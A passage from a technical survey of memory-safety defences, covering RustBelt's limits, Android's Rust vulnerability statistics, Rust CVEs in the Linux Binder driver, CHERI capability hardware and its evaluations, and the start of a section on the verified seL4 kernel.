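The benefit is that the laborious work grows with the number of unsafe libraries, not with the size of the programs that use them. But the condition on the left of the formula is easy to overlook. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) summarises RustBelt as showing that safe code cannot have undefined behaviour even when it uses libraries with unsafe internals. This holds only for libraries that somebody has verified. Jung's blog post *RustBelt* (2017) lists the ones his group verified, including `Rc`, `Cell`, `Mutex` and the function that starts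 a thread. A typical application also uses libraries that nobody has verified, and for those the formula only specifies what would have to be proved.

The proof also applies to a model of Rust. Jung writes that the model leaves out unwinding, the clean-up that a Rust program can perform after a failed check. Even so, the work revealed a bug in the standard library. The compiler allowed threads to share a `MutexGuard` (the object that represents holding a lock) in cases where this was unsafe.

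RustBelt also does not cover the compiler that people actually run. Kern remarks that the type systems of production languages tend not to be entirely sound, and Rust's compiler has had soundness bugs. A library called cve-rs, published in 2024, exploits one in the lifetime checks to produce buffer overflows and use-after-free errors without any `unsafe` blocks. The code it needs is contrived, so ordinary programmers are unlikely to write it by accident. But an attacker could deliberately submit such code to a service that accepts Rust source from strangers and relies on the compiler to contain it.

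### Android's figures

Google's Android team has the best evidence on what happens when a large project changes language. Around 2019 it began to write new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old C and C++ in place. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities that year to 24% in 2024, according to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024). In 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time. Vander Stoep published the 2025 figure in November, when the year's total was already nearly complete because of Android's 90-day patch window. The number of memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025).

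Most of Android's code was still in C and C++ in 2024, so it may seem odd that the flaws fell so fast. Google's explanation is that flaws are concentrated in new code. People find and fix them over time, and if τ is the average lifetime of a flaw, the fraction left after t years is

e^(−t/τ)

With a mean flaw lifetime of τ = 2.5 years, five-year-old code has about 7.4 (e²) times fewer flaws per line than new code. With the longer lifetimes from an academic study, the factor is 3.4. A project that stops adding C++ can therefore expect its memory-safety flaws to decline even if it rewrites none of its existing code.

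Vander Stoep also reports that Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust had one potential memory-safety vulnerability, which the team fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with his historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. Roughly 4% of the Rust code is inside `unsafe` blocks.

The switch also had practical benefits. Google had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and reviewers spent about 25% less time on Rust. This probably affects whether other firms follow, since they tend to keep a defence optional if it slows developers down.

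### The near miss

The one Rust flaw, CVE-2025-48530, was in CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes AVIF images. A decoder is an attractive target because strangers can send images to a phone. CrabbyAVIF's unsafe code could write past the end of a buffer. The Hacker News reports a severity of 8.1 out of 10 and says an attacker could have used the flaw to run code remotely. Google patched it in August 2025.

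The team later found that Android's allocator, Scudo, would have prevented exploitation. Scudo surrounds some blocks, generally the large ones, with guard pages, which are memory the program may not touch. This overflow was linear, meaning it wrote one byte after another without gaps, so it would have run into a guard page and the attacker could only have caused a crash when the processor stopped the program.

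Vander Stoep says that Scudo made the flaw unexploitable "deterministically", which is true for a linear overflow. But if an attacker can choose which slot to write to, the write could land beyond the guard page, just as it can skip a stack canary. Scudo is also only Android's default allocator, and Google was still trying to make it mandatory for phone makers, so the same flaw might have been exploitable on a device with another allocator.

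The guard pages also helped to find the flaw by turning silent corruption into a crash, although it was not clear from the crash reports that an overflow was the cause, which delayed the response. This is slightly at odds with Google's expectation, a year earlier, that it would rely less on mitigations as more code became memory-safe. Google cited a QR code generator in the Chromium browser, which ran 20 times faster after engineers rewrote it in Rust and removed its sandbox. The generator may well be fine without a sandbox, but a decoder containing unsafe code clearly benefits from a second barrier.

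### Do the figures hold up?

Android had 223 memory flaws in 2019, and Google projected 36 for 2024 from the 27 it had counted by September, a drop of more than four fifths. Memory flaws also fell from 76% of all flaws to 24%, but some of that change came from an increase in other kinds of flaw. A rough calculation from the published figures gives about 70 other flaws in 2019 and 114 in 2024, a rise of around 60%. Had there still been only 70 in 2024, memory flaws would have made up 34% of the total.

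The count could also mislead, because it depends on how hard people look for flaws. Google notes that memory flaws rose slightly in 2023, a year with unusually many reports. It also says parallel work on the safety of its C and C++ code may have contributed to the fall. Nobody assigned languages to parts of Android at random, so the data can't separate these causes cleanly.

The comparison of densities rests on a single event, which is a very small sample. Suppose flaws occur independently, and that m is the number to be expected in 5 million lines. The Poisson distribution then gives the chance of finding exactly k:

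P(k) = e^(−m) m^k / k!

A 95% interval for m excludes values that would make the observed count improbably high or improbably low. At the lower limit, the chance of one or more flaws is 2.5%, so 1 − e^(−m) = 0.025 and m is about 0.025. At the upper limit, the chance of one or none is 2.5%, so e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.025 and m is about 5.57. Dividing by 5 gives a range of about 0.005 to 1.1 flaws per million lines. The density in C and C++ is about 900 times even the top of that range.

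The interval accounts only for chance, but people have also had more time to search the old C++ for flaws. If Rust flaws are found at the same rate as others (τ = 2.5 years) and all of Android's Rust were only one year old, people would so far have found 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%, of its flaws. The true density would then be about three times the measured density.

The figure for C and C++ deserves some suspicion too. Vander Stoep doesn't explain how he arrived at 1,000 per million. Android must have well over 5 million lines of C and C++, since they made up most of its code, and at that density they would contain more than 5,000 memory flaws. At the 2019 rate of 223 a year, it would take over two decades to report that many. The 1,000 presumably includes flaws that never reached the yearly totals, such as those that Google's own testers caught, or else it describes new code. A tenfold cut is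 a fairly harsh way to allow for this. The table applies these corrections one after another:

| Assumption | Rust, per million lines | C and C++, per million lines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's figures as published | 0.2 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Upper end of the interval for Rust | 1.1 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Also, only a third of Rust flaws found so far | 3.4 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Also, C and C++ density overstated tenfold | 3.4 | 100 | 30 |

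Even when every doubt is counted against the gap, as in the last row, a factor of 30 remains. The exact factor is unknown, but it's hard to think of a reasonable correction that would remove the gap.

A similar calculation is evidence against the complaint that Rust merely moves the danger into unsafe code. Four per cent of the 5 million lines of Rust, or 200,000 lines, are unsafe. If they had vulnerabilities at the same density as Google's C code, they would contain about 200, and Google found one. Vander Stoep says he doesn't know exactly why, but he suggests that most of Rust's checks stay on in unsafe code, that wrapping the code lets people reason about it locally, and that reviewers look harder at anything marked `unsafe`.

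There is less independent data. RustSec's volunteers, who collect advisories about public Rust libraries, had recorded more than 900 vulnerabilities by October 2026, according to *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026). *RustGo* reports that 131 of the 581 from 2016 to 2023, or about 22%, were memory bugs. *RustMizan* (2026) cites older studies in which memory and concurrency problems together made up almost two thirds of reported issues. These two figures count different things in different samples, and neither is given per line of code, so they can't confirm or refute Google's densities. They do show that memory flaws occur regularly in Rust libraries. Android's code is probably better than average because Google's reviewers check it.

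Bug labels can mislead even more than shares. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) found that under 10% of the bugs that fuzzing uncovered in Rust projects were labelled "vulnerability", compared with 46.3% in Java projects. Java is memory-safe too, so the label can't be a measure of memory safety.

### Old code and the border with C

Rust's guarantees don't extend to code in other languages. In October 2026, a use-after-free in the Linux kernel's code for TCP, which carries most internet traffic, received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic says it exploited the flaw to run commands with full privileges on servers that use a multipath variant of TCP.

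Google's plan relies on old code getting safer as people find its flaws. But the average lifetimes of flaws in its formula come from past searches. If search suddenly improves, flaws that would have stayed hidden for a decade can all be found at around the same time, and attackers may find them first. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, described something like this at the Rust Week conference in May 2026. According to a ZDNet report reproduced by SoylentNews, he said that AI tools had set off a flood of serious findings and that the kernel team was issuing about 13 CVEs a day.

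He estimated that Rust would remove 60% of the kernel's bugs, mainly unchecked errors and forgotten locks. But he wants it used only for new code, and told the audience not to rewrite existing C unless they maintain that code. That advice depends on rewriting being a lot of work, which AI-assisted porting might change. For now, the kernel will contain both languages, and data will constantly pass between them.

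Some flaws arise at that border. Kroah-Hartman's example was one of the first Rust components in the kernel, which draws a QR code on the screen after a crash. The Rust routine received a buffer and its size but never checked the size, so it could write outside the buffer. A C function that receives an address and a length has the same problem. Rust's bounds checks only work after a programmer has combined the two into a Rust object with the correct length, and that step requires unsafe code.

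### The Linux kernel's first Rust CVE

The first CVE for Rust code in the Linux kernel came on 16 December 2025, for a flaw in the Rust version of Binder. *CVE-2025-68260* (2025), its record in the open-source vulnerability database OSV, includes the faulty reasoning that led to the flaw.

Binder keeps some of its items in linked lists, where each item points to its neighbours. Removing an item means changing the neighbours' pointers, which is safe only if no other thread is changing them at the same time. The code removed items in an `unsafe` block. A comment above it justified this on the grounds that an item is always in its owner's list or in no list, so a thread with exclusive access to that list can remove the item safely.

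Another function, `Node::release`, made this false. It locked the list, moved all the items to a temporary list, released the lock, and then went through the temporary list. During that last step, a second thread could lock the original list and remove an item that was now in the temporary one. Both threads then changed the same pointers, which corrupted memory. The fix takes items directly off the original list. The flaw affected Linux 6.18.0, and version 6.18.1 fixed it.

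This is the `get` and `grow` problem in production code. The programmer followed good practice by writing down the assumption, but only a failure showed that it was wrong.

The severity score of 7.8 is based on the assumption that a local attacker could read and change data, but Kroah-Hartman wrote that the flaw only causes a crash and that the corruption can't be exploited. LWN's *Quotes of the week* (2025) reproduces his message, which adds that the team issued 159 other kernel CVEs for C code the same day. That comparison doesn't account for the kernel containing far more C than Rust.

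The crash log in the record comes from a kernel built for Android 16, so Android's Rust arguably had two memory-safety flaws a month after Vander Stoep counted one. If the driver belongs among his 5 million lines, the estimate doubles to 0.4 per million lines and the upper limit rises to about 1.4, which narrows the gap from 900 times to roughly 700.

Binder has had more Rust CVEs since, of quite different kinds. In one, an empty list of files led the driver to attempt an eight-byte write outside a buffer. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-23194* explains that a check caught the write and returned an error. The mistake came from a convention in the C version, where zero had a special meaning. Tenable's *CVE-2026-23194* still rates it "high", so a count of severe Rust CVEs would include a case in which the protection worked. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64466* describes another, a memory leak caused by objects that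 keep one another from being freed. Safe Rust allows leaks, which can exhaust a machine's memory but don't let anyone read or overwrite it.

Two flaws from May 2026 are more worrying in combination. Binder gives each process a region of memory that the process can read but not change. OSV's *CVE-2026-43434* (2026) describes how a process could swap that region for a writable one at the same address. The Rust code looked up the region by address, through the C part of the kernel, and didn't check that it was still the right one. The process could then change its own Binder messages. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-43433* (2026), the driver also copied some values into that region and read them back later without checking whether they had changed. A process that could alter them in between might, in the worst case, gain the message sender's privileges.

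In the second flaw, the driver read a valid memory location and relied on its contents without verifying them. This requires no invalid memory access, so a compiler that checks bounds and lifetimes would not reject the code.

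## CHERI capability hardware

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is meant to protect existing C and C++ code, which Rust's checks don't protect, without rewriting it. Developers recompile the code, usually with small changes, for a processor that checks every memory access against limits stored in the pointer. The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began the work in 2010.

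CHERI extends a processor's instruction set, which defines the instructions the processor accepts and what each one does. Arm built Morello, a prototype processor and development board with the extension. CheriBSD, a research version of the FreeBSD operating system, runs on Morello. CHERIoT, which started at Microsoft, is a separate platform for microcontrollers, the small processors inside appliances and industrial equipment.

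### From pointer to capability

On an ordinary 64-bit processor, a pointer is just a number. A program can calculate any number and use it as an address, and the hardware checks only whether the program may access that page, a region of several thousand bytes. CHERI replaces the pointer with a capability, an unforgeable token that names a piece of memory and carries the right to use it. On Morello, a capability consists of:

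- an address of 64 bits, as before;
- bounds, which limit the addresses it can reach;
- permissions, such as reading, writing or running code;
- a type, which can mark the capability as sealed, so that no program can change it or access memory through it until code with the right key unseals it;
- a tag, a single bit that shows whether the rest is a genuine capability.

The bounds, permissions and type share 64 bits. Two exact addresses would not fit, so CHERI compresses the bounds. The bounds are exact for small objects and slightly rounded for large ones, so the allocator has to leave some padding between large objects.

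A program cannot address the tag. The hardware keeps one tag for every aligned 16-byte unit of memory, where ordinary instructions cannot reach it. Before a program reads or writes n bytes at address a, the processor checks that

tag = 1, the capability is unsealed, it has the permission needed, and base ≤ a and a + n ≤ top

where top is the first address beyond the object. If any condition fails, the processor raises a fault instead of performing the access.

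A program can derive a new capability from one it holds, but the new one can't be stronger:

base′ ≥ base, top′ ≤ top, permissions′ ⊆ permissions

When the computer starts, the operating system receives capabilities for all of memory, and it gives each process smaller ones. An allocator might hold a capability for a megabyte and derive a 16-byte one from it when the program asks for that much memory. The program can't widen the smaller capability, because no ordinary instruction enlarges bounds. It also can't forge a wider capability by writing its bits, because storing ordinary data clears the tag on the memory it overwrites.

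Programs need to move their pointers, so special instructions copy a capability along with its tag. An attacker who gains control of one of these copy operations can put a genuine capability in the wrong place but can't make a new one.

### One overflow on two machines

The C function `record_score` from earlier writes to whatever slot a network message names. In this example, its array of 16 numbers occupies addresses 1024 to 1151, its return address is stored at 1184, and the attacker sends slot 20.

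On an ordinary processor, the program calculates the address 1024 + 20 × 8 = 1184 and writes the attacker's value there, over the return address, so the attacker takes control when the function returns.

On a CHERI processor:

1. The compiled function creates a capability for the array, with base 1024 and top 1152.
2. The program adds 160 to the capability's address, which becomes 1184. The bounds don't change. CHERI allows an address to stray a little way outside them, because real C programs do this and come back before they use the pointer.
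3. The write would end at 1192, which is beyond 1152. The processor raises a fault and writes nothing, and the operating system normally stops the program.

The programmer did not change the function. An attacker who chooses which slot to write to can skip over a stack canary, but the capability's bounds apply to every slot.

How well these bounds protect memory depends on the software that sets them. If the software mistakenly let the capability cover the whole stack, the attacker's write would succeed. But the return address is also a capability, and overwriting it with the attacker's eight bytes would clear its tag, so the processor would not jump to it. The attacker could still change ordinary data inside the mistaken bounds, such as a flag that records whether a user is an administrator.

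A similar gap exists inside single objects. By default, the compiler puts bounds around a whole record, so an overflow from one field into the next causes no fault. Developers can turn on a stricter option that puts bounds around each field.

### Use after free

Bounds alone do not give temporal safety. After a program frees a block, the old capability still has its tag, and its bounds still describe the same memory. CheriBSD deals with this in software. In the earlier `session` example, where a program frees a session and then calls a function through the old pointer, the following happens:

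1. `free` puts the session's block in quarantine instead of offering it for reuse.
2. The program asks for memory for the attacker's message and gets a different block.
3. If the program now calls `s->on_close`, it reads the old contents of the session, which the attacker's message has not touched.
4. Once enough memory is in quarantine, the kernel searches the process for capabilities that point into it and clears their tags. The tags let the kernel distinguish a pointer from a number that merely looks like one.
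5. The allocator can then reuse the block. Any later use of `s` causes a fault.

CheriBSD therefore prevents use after reallocation, which most use-after-free exploits need, but a program can still read a freed block while it is in quarantine. CHERIoT's developers say their system deterministically prevents any use after free, including such reads. When a CHERIoT program loads a pointer from memory, the processor checks whether the object has been freed and, if so, clears the pointer's tag.

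CheriBSD's protection also covers only the heap of ordinary programs. A capability to a variable on the stack remains valid after the function returns, and the CheriBSD kernel doesn't yet apply the scheme to its own memory. This partly explains why descriptions of CHERI conflict. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025), a study for the UK's defence laboratory, states that CHERI provides no temporal safety. This is true of the basic capability check, but CheriBSD does provide temporal safety for the heap. A buyer therefore needs to know which operating system a product uses and whether revocation, the clearing of old tags, is turned on.

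### What the instruction-set proofs establish

If an instruction set contained a way to forge capabilities, every chip built to it would have the same vulnerability, and no update could fix it. The CHERI researchers therefore proved a theorem about the design, first for CHERI-MIPS, an early research version, and then for Morello. They describe the work on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge's security researchers.

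The theorem is called reachable capability monotonicity. Running code starts with a set of capabilities it can reach, either directly in registers or by following other capabilities through memory. Until control passes to another security domain, for example when the program calls the operating system, the code can obtain only capabilities that can be derived from that set by the permitted operations. This holds for any machine code, including code written by an attacker.

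The proof is an induction, like the argument for `TrustedSqlString`. The researchers showed two things for each instruction:

1. Any capability it writes to a register is one that the program could legally derive from the instruction's inputs. The only exceptions are the defined ways of entering another domain.
2. Any memory access it makes has the authority of a capability with suitable bounds and permissions.

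If every step has these properties, so does any sequence of steps. The proof was difficult because Morello's specification is so long. It has 62,000 lines, compared with about 7,000 for CHERI-MIPS, and grew to 210,000 when translated into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle. Two people spent about 24 person-months on the main Morello proof. They found three errors in the specification that would have made the theorem false, and Arm fixed them before it manufactured the chip.

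The researchers acknowledge that they proved a property of the specification and did not verify the circuits of the Morello chip. The specification doesn't describe timing, so the theorem can't rule out side channels, including those from speculative execution. The proof covers a single sequence of instructions at a time and not interaction between processor cores. It assumes that no external debugger is active and that the mapping from a program's addresses to physical memory stays fixed, so the system software that manages this mapping has to be trusted. The translation from Arm's specification language into Isabelle is also unverified.

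The theorem also doesn't limit how much C contains at the start. If the compiler, the allocator or the operating system gives a piece of code too much authority, the hardware will allow the code to use all of it.

### Estimates from past vulnerabilities

Microsoft's security response team examined the memory-safety vulnerabilities reported to it in 2019 to work out which ones CHERI would have stopped. Joly, ElSherei and Amar (2020) concluded in *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* that CHERI, together with other mitigations, would have stopped at least two thirds of them. According to Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022), spatial safety combined with existing mitigations would have prevented about 43% of the vulnerabilities, and adding heap temporal safety would raise this to almost 70%.

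These percentages probably refer to memory-safety reports, as in 2020, although the 2022 article gives them as shares of all "vulnerabilities submitted". People commonly put memory flaws at about 70% of all vulnerabilities, so if the article's wording were right, CHERI would have stopped practically every memory flaw. Microsoft assessed these cases in theory, without running an attack for each.

Kernels benefit less from CHERI. In *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classified 439 Linux and FreeBSD vulnerabilities by hand, with at least two people judging each. They found that CHERI would block 61% with revocation and 35% without it. CheriBSD's kernel currently lacks revocation, so the 35% figure applies. Li, Zhang and colleagues doubt whether anyone can make revocation fast enough for kernels, because kernels allocate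 and free memory so often (Linux does it for every network packet).

Under any scheme, CHERI would not stop most of the remaining flaws, which include double frees, reads of uninitialised memory, leaks and missing permission checks. Li and colleagues also found places where the kernel deliberately creates very broad capabilities. One macro returns a capability that covers all physical memory, so an attacker who could reach the macro through a logic flaw would gain broad access to memory.

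The same paper compares CHERI with Rust on a set of flaws in Linux device drivers. Rust would have prevented 84%, CHERI with revocation 70%, and CHERI without it 38%. Rust prevents more because its type system also rules out some mistakes that aren't bad memory accesses. But using Rust means rewriting each driver, while CHERI often requires changing only a couple of lines.

The CHERIoT project made a broader comparison and scored its own platform against all of MITRE's 2025 Top 25:

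| Result on CHERIoT | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by recompiling | 6 | out-of-bounds write, out-of-bounds read, use after free |
| Stopped by its software model | 5 | missing authorization, path traversal |
| Not stopped | 6 | missing authentication |
| Not applicable to embedded devices | 8 | cross-site scripting, SQL injection, operating-system command injection |

All six entries in the first row are memory flaws, and the project says any CHERI platform would do the same for five of them. The exception is use after free, which other CHERI systems usually, but not always, make unexploitable.

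The scoring in the second row is more generous. It includes path traversal, in which an attacker asks for a file outside the permitted folder, even though CHERIoT did not yet have a file system when the project did the scoring. It also includes missing authorization. The software requires a capability for each sensitive operation, so a forgotten check tends to make the operation fail, but only if programmers follow this pattern.

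The last row also depends on the device. A sensor may have no web interface or command shell, but a home router often has both. Operating-system command injection has the most entries of any weakness in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws.

### An exploit can fail for the wrong reason

An exploit written for an ordinary processor can fail on a CHERI machine even if the protection is broken, because CHERI changes the layout of memory and many exploits depend on exact positions. Running an attack is therefore not necessarily better evidence than a paper review.

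*Distinguishing Exploit Failure from Effective CHERI Protection on RISC-V* (Hinterdorfer, Schlägl and Große) works through an example of an exploit that overflows a buffer with filler letters followed by the address of the attacker's code, which replaces the saved return address. The saved return address takes up eight bytes on an ordinary 64-bit processor but sixteen on CHERI, where the first half holds the address and the second half holds the bounds and permissions. On CHERI, the unmodified exploit writes filler over the address and writes the attacker's address over the bounds and permissions.

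Even with the protection turned off, the processor would try to jump to an address made of the letter A and crash, so a tester who saw only the crash might wrongly conclude that CHERI had worked.

The paper avoids this mistake by running each attack twice on a simulated processor. The adapted exploit had to take control of the program with the protection off and fail with it on. The paper tests nine textbook attacks this way, every applicable one in a well-known collection, and correct CHERI protection stopped all nine. When the simulator was set to record violations and continue, the worked example broke two separate rules: the overflow exceeded the buffer's bounds, and the damaged return address had lost its tag.

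Anyone reading a report of a blocked attack should therefore ask whether somebody adapted the exploit to CHERI's layout and confirmed that it worked without the protection. If nobody did, it helps to know where the program stopped, because a bounds fault on the line that contains the overflow is much stronger evidence than an unexplained crash later.

### Replaying known flaws

A researcher who blogs as roundofthree tested a version of the web server nginx with planted flaws. The US research agency DARPA had prepared it for AIxCC, a competition for AI systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. The researcher ported it to CheriBSD on a Morello board and sent it the published inputs, which trigger the flaws but aren't designed to take over the server.

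Fourteen flaws were public at the time. CHERI caught every out-of-bounds access the researcher could test. The one remaining out-of-bounds flaw could not be tested because it was in code that only runs on Linux. CHERI also caught two overflows that the organisers had not listed, one of them after an apparently harmless request.

Memory layout can hide an overflow during testing. One input overflowed a field of a record into its neighbours and crashed the server on Ubuntu Linux. It had no visible effect on CheriBSD, because larger pointers had added padding to the record. A longer input caused a bounds fault. So did the original input after the researcher turned on bounds for individual fields, which they had forgotten to do.

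As CheriBSD's design would suggest, none of the three use-after-free flaws caused an immediate fault. Two seemed to let an attacker do nothing worse than cause a crash. The third let an unauthorised visitor read details of the server's processor, memory and operating system from a freed block. The blog's results table includes this leak but lists the flaw as mitigated, because CheriBSD prevents the more serious attack in which another object replaces the freed one.

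In spring 2026, CHERI's developers tested it against CVE-2026-4747, a stack overflow that an AI model had discovered in FreeBSD's kernel. CheriBSD contains the same code. *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* (Davis, 2026) reports that a researcher in the Cambridge CHERI group studied the public exploits and wrote a program that performs their first step, the overflow. The processor detected a bounds violation and stopped the overflow before it corrupted any memory.

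The changed layout can't explain this result, because the fault occurred at the overflow itself. The kernel still had to shut down, so an attacker could restart the machine remotely but not control it. Davis, whose company Capabilities Limited develops CHERI software, describes this as a drop in severity from critical to high. The test was also small. The researcher had no reason to go beyond the first step, and nobody tried to find another way into CheriBSD with the same flaw.

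### Attacks on the surrounding software

Two groups have made more hostile attempts. In the conference talk *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, Joly and Amar (2021) describe attacking a browser's JavaScript engine on behalf of Microsoft. They knew old exploits would not work unchanged, so they designed new ones for CHERI.

In one attack, Joly and Amar tricked the engine into treating an object as a different, larger type and read beyond its end. CHERI should have stopped the read, but the engine's own allocator gave objects bounds of 16 kilobytes. The developers later fixed this in an experimental version. In another attack, Joly and Amar planted a use-after-free flaw that exposed part of the stack. Without forging any capabilities, they used the flaw to copy genuine ones to places where they didn't belong, and eventually ran a command of their choice.

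The planted flaw was unusually convenient, so this attack is little evidence of how often real programs would be vulnerable. It does show that an attacker can turn a temporal flaw into full control under CHERI's rules. CheriBSD's later protection for freed memory would not have covered this flaw, because it was on the stack. Joly and Amar still called CHERI a "game changer" and considered out-of-bounds flaws solved wherever software sets the bounds correctly.

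The second group attacked compartments. CHERI's designers hope to divide a program into parts that can't reach one another's memory, even within a single process. An image library, for example, would receive only a capability for the image. Operating systems usually provide this isolation with separate processes, which is slower.

*A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues, January 2026) assumes that an attacker already controls the code of one library, perhaps because somebody tampered with it before the developer installed it, and wants a secret that belongs to the main program. The researchers wrote their attacks specifically for CHERI, so the warning about unadapted exploits doesn't apply.

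Researchers found four ways for a library to escape its compartment on Morello Linux, a version of Linux for the Morello board. Two of them also worked on CheriBSD with its extra protections on. In some cases, trusted code had left capabilities in memory that the library could later read. In others, a system function returned a record that gave the library far more authority than it needed. With one leaked capability, the library could search for others and follow them through the program's memory. In a demonstration on CheriBSD, it read a private encryption key.

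The hardware guarantee held throughout. The library used only genuine capabilities, and it reached each one by following others, as the monotonicity theorem allows. The operating systems had put too much within its reach. The paper also attributes the problem to the systems' software rather than the architecture, and it proposes repairs such as sealing the record that exposed too much. CheriBSD already has an experimental feature that gives each library its own stack, which completely stopped one of the four attacks.

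This distinction helps whoever has to fix the problem, but the key has still been stolen. In the general formula, the hardware's P is "no code obtains a capability it could not derive". The key's owner wanted "the library cannot read my key", which also depends on all the trusted software that handles capabilities.

### What CHERI costs and where it runs

Well-written C programs such as OpenSSH often need no changes to run on CHERI, according to Davis (2026) in *Bringing memory safety to BSD with CHERI*. Operating systems, browsers and language runtimes need many changes because they handle pointers in unusual ways. Porting Chromium, a browser with more than 40 million lines of code, took about 18 person-months to reach basic functionality. Li and colleagues report that converting the FreeBSD kernel to use capabilities everywhere took seven months, though work on CHERI support had started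 years earlier.

Teams without CHERI experience had a harder time. Faily studied 15 teams from industry and universities that spent up to a year porting defence software to Morello. Many had to scale back their plans. They struggled with missing libraries, unstable tools and outdated documentation, and some found performance a problem.

Part of the slowdown comes from larger pointers. The `session` record in the earlier example holds one pointer and one number. It occupies 16 bytes on an ordinary 64-bit machine and 32 on Morello, because the pointer doubles in size and has to start at a multiple of 16 bytes. Programs that store many pointers therefore use more memory and fit less of their data in the processor's cache. Revocation adds short pauses and searches through memory. Faily's study deliberately used no numerical measures, so it doesn't show how much slower the software became. On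 the hardware side, CHERIoT's developers say their processor core is very slightly larger than a comparable one with conventional memory protection.

Few CHERI machines exist. Arm made a limited number of Morello boards, for evaluation only. On 4 March 2026, CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) announced the first CHERIoT silicon, a chip from SCI Semiconductor that runs at up to 250 MHz. A co-founder of the company wrote the announcement. The company had said in CHERIoT (2025) that it would move to mass production in 2026. Larger RISC-V processors with CHERI are in development, and the organisation behind RISC-V is standardising the CHERI extension.

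FreeBSD 16 should bring CHERI to a mainstream operating system. At the end of January 2026, its CHERI kernel compiled, but nobody had tested it. Davis's schedule has spatial safety for ordinary programs ready by September 2026, library compartments by February 2027 and heap temporal safety by June 2027. The plan doesn't include temporal safety for the kernel.

Criminals and spies have therefore had almost no reason to attack CHERI, so the absence of known break-ins is very little evidence that it is secure. The porting projects didn't make up for this lack of attacks. None of Faily's 15 teams set out to make its product secure, and most of their testing checked only whether the software still worked. The CHERI developers and the nginx researcher tested CHERI against flaws that were already public. Joly and Amar made a serious attempt to break it, but they worked on early software in 2020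 and 2021. The CHERI Research Centre at Cambridge runs its public website on a Morello board, which at least exposes one machine to strangers, and it lists adversarial evaluation as ongoing research.

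## The seL4 kernel and other formally verified software

The CHERI theorem covers an instruction set, and the libraries that escaped their compartments did so through faults in the operating systems running on it. The seL4 project aims to prove the core of an operating system correct. A research group in Sydney, now part of the University of New South Wales, finished the first proof in 2009. The group's members and Proofcraft, a company they founded, have been extending it since.

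### What a kernel controls

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode. It decides which memory and devices each program can use and which program runs next. It controls access to memory through page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory. If a mail program and a game run on the same phone, the page tables prevent the game from accessing the mail program's memory.

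An attacker who takes over the kernel can edit those tables, read the mail, or change the mail program's code while it runs. Writing the mail program in safe Rust would not prevent this, because Rust's checks apply only to the program's own use of memory.

Mainstream kernels are large enough to contain many bugs that attackers might exploit. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, uses a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines and concludes that mainstream operating systems, with tens of millions of lines, contain thousands of faults. A microkernel reduces the danger by moving file systems, network code and device drivers out of the kernel into ordinary processes, so a faulty driver can damage only what the kernel lets it reach. Commercial microkernels such as QNX have still had critical vulnerabilities, but seL4 has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines, few enough for people to verify.

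Like CHERI, seL4 controls access with capabilities. Each capability refers to an object that the kernel manages, such as a thread, a message channel or a page of memory. The kernel stores capabilities where programs can't write. A program can stop a thread only if it holds a capability to that thread.

### From specification to machine code

The main theorem is functional correctness: the kernel behaves only as its specification allows. The proof connects several descriptions of the same kernel:

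1. The abstract specification defines what each system call does to the kernel's state, but not how.
2. The design specification adds more detail about how the kernel does it.
3. The C code is what the programmers wrote.
4. The binary is the machine code that the processor runs.

Write B(X) for the set of all behaviours possible at level X. The proofs establish that

B(binary) ⊆ B(C code) ⊆ B(design) ⊆ B(abstract specification)

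If the abstract specification never lets a program write to another's memory without permission, the binary doesn't either. People can then reason about the short specification instead of the code.

The proofs that reach down to the C code rule out programming errors. The team wrote them in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every logical step. Isabelle lets users write "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof. The team removed its last "sorry" on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

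The proof from C to binary rules out compiler errors. Verifying the compiler, GCC, would be a huge task because it has hundreds of thousands of lines. Separate tools instead compare GCC's output for the kernel with the meaning the proof gives to the C code. The comparison would also catch a difference between the C semantics used by GCC and by the proof, such as whether signed addition can wrap around. This step relies partly on automatic solvers, which give less assurance than Isabelle.

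### Why correct code cannot overflow a buffer

The theorem doesn't mention buffers, yet it excludes buffer overflows. To see why, take the earlier C function `record_score`, which writes to whichever of 16 slots a network message names, and ignore its call to `report`. A specification might read:

record(slot, value):
if 0 ≤ slot ≤ 15, then scores[slot] becomes value and nothing else changes;
otherwise, nothing changes.

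Proving the C code correct requires showing that it behaves as specified for every slot and every value. It does for slots 0 to 15. With slot 20, nothing should change, but the code overwrites the return address. The proof can't be completed until the programmer adds the missing bounds check.

Other memory errors would also violate the specification. A write to a freed object changes data that should have stayed the same. Dereferencing a null pointer can crash the kernel, which the specification doesn't allow. The proof also has to show that undefined behaviour never occurs, since its effects could fall outside the specification.

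Functional correctness also rules out mistakes that a memory-safe language allows. If the programmer wrote the value to slot 3 whenever the message named slot 2, the program would compile in Rust and run without an error, but the proof would fail.

Now suppose that only the referee should be able to record scores. The specification above doesn't mention a referee, so a correct program lets any player record any score. The error is in the specification, so the proof still succeeds. Heiser points out that nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect of it, because their expectations are informal. The team next wrote down some of those expectations and proved that the specification meets them.

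### What the security proofs add

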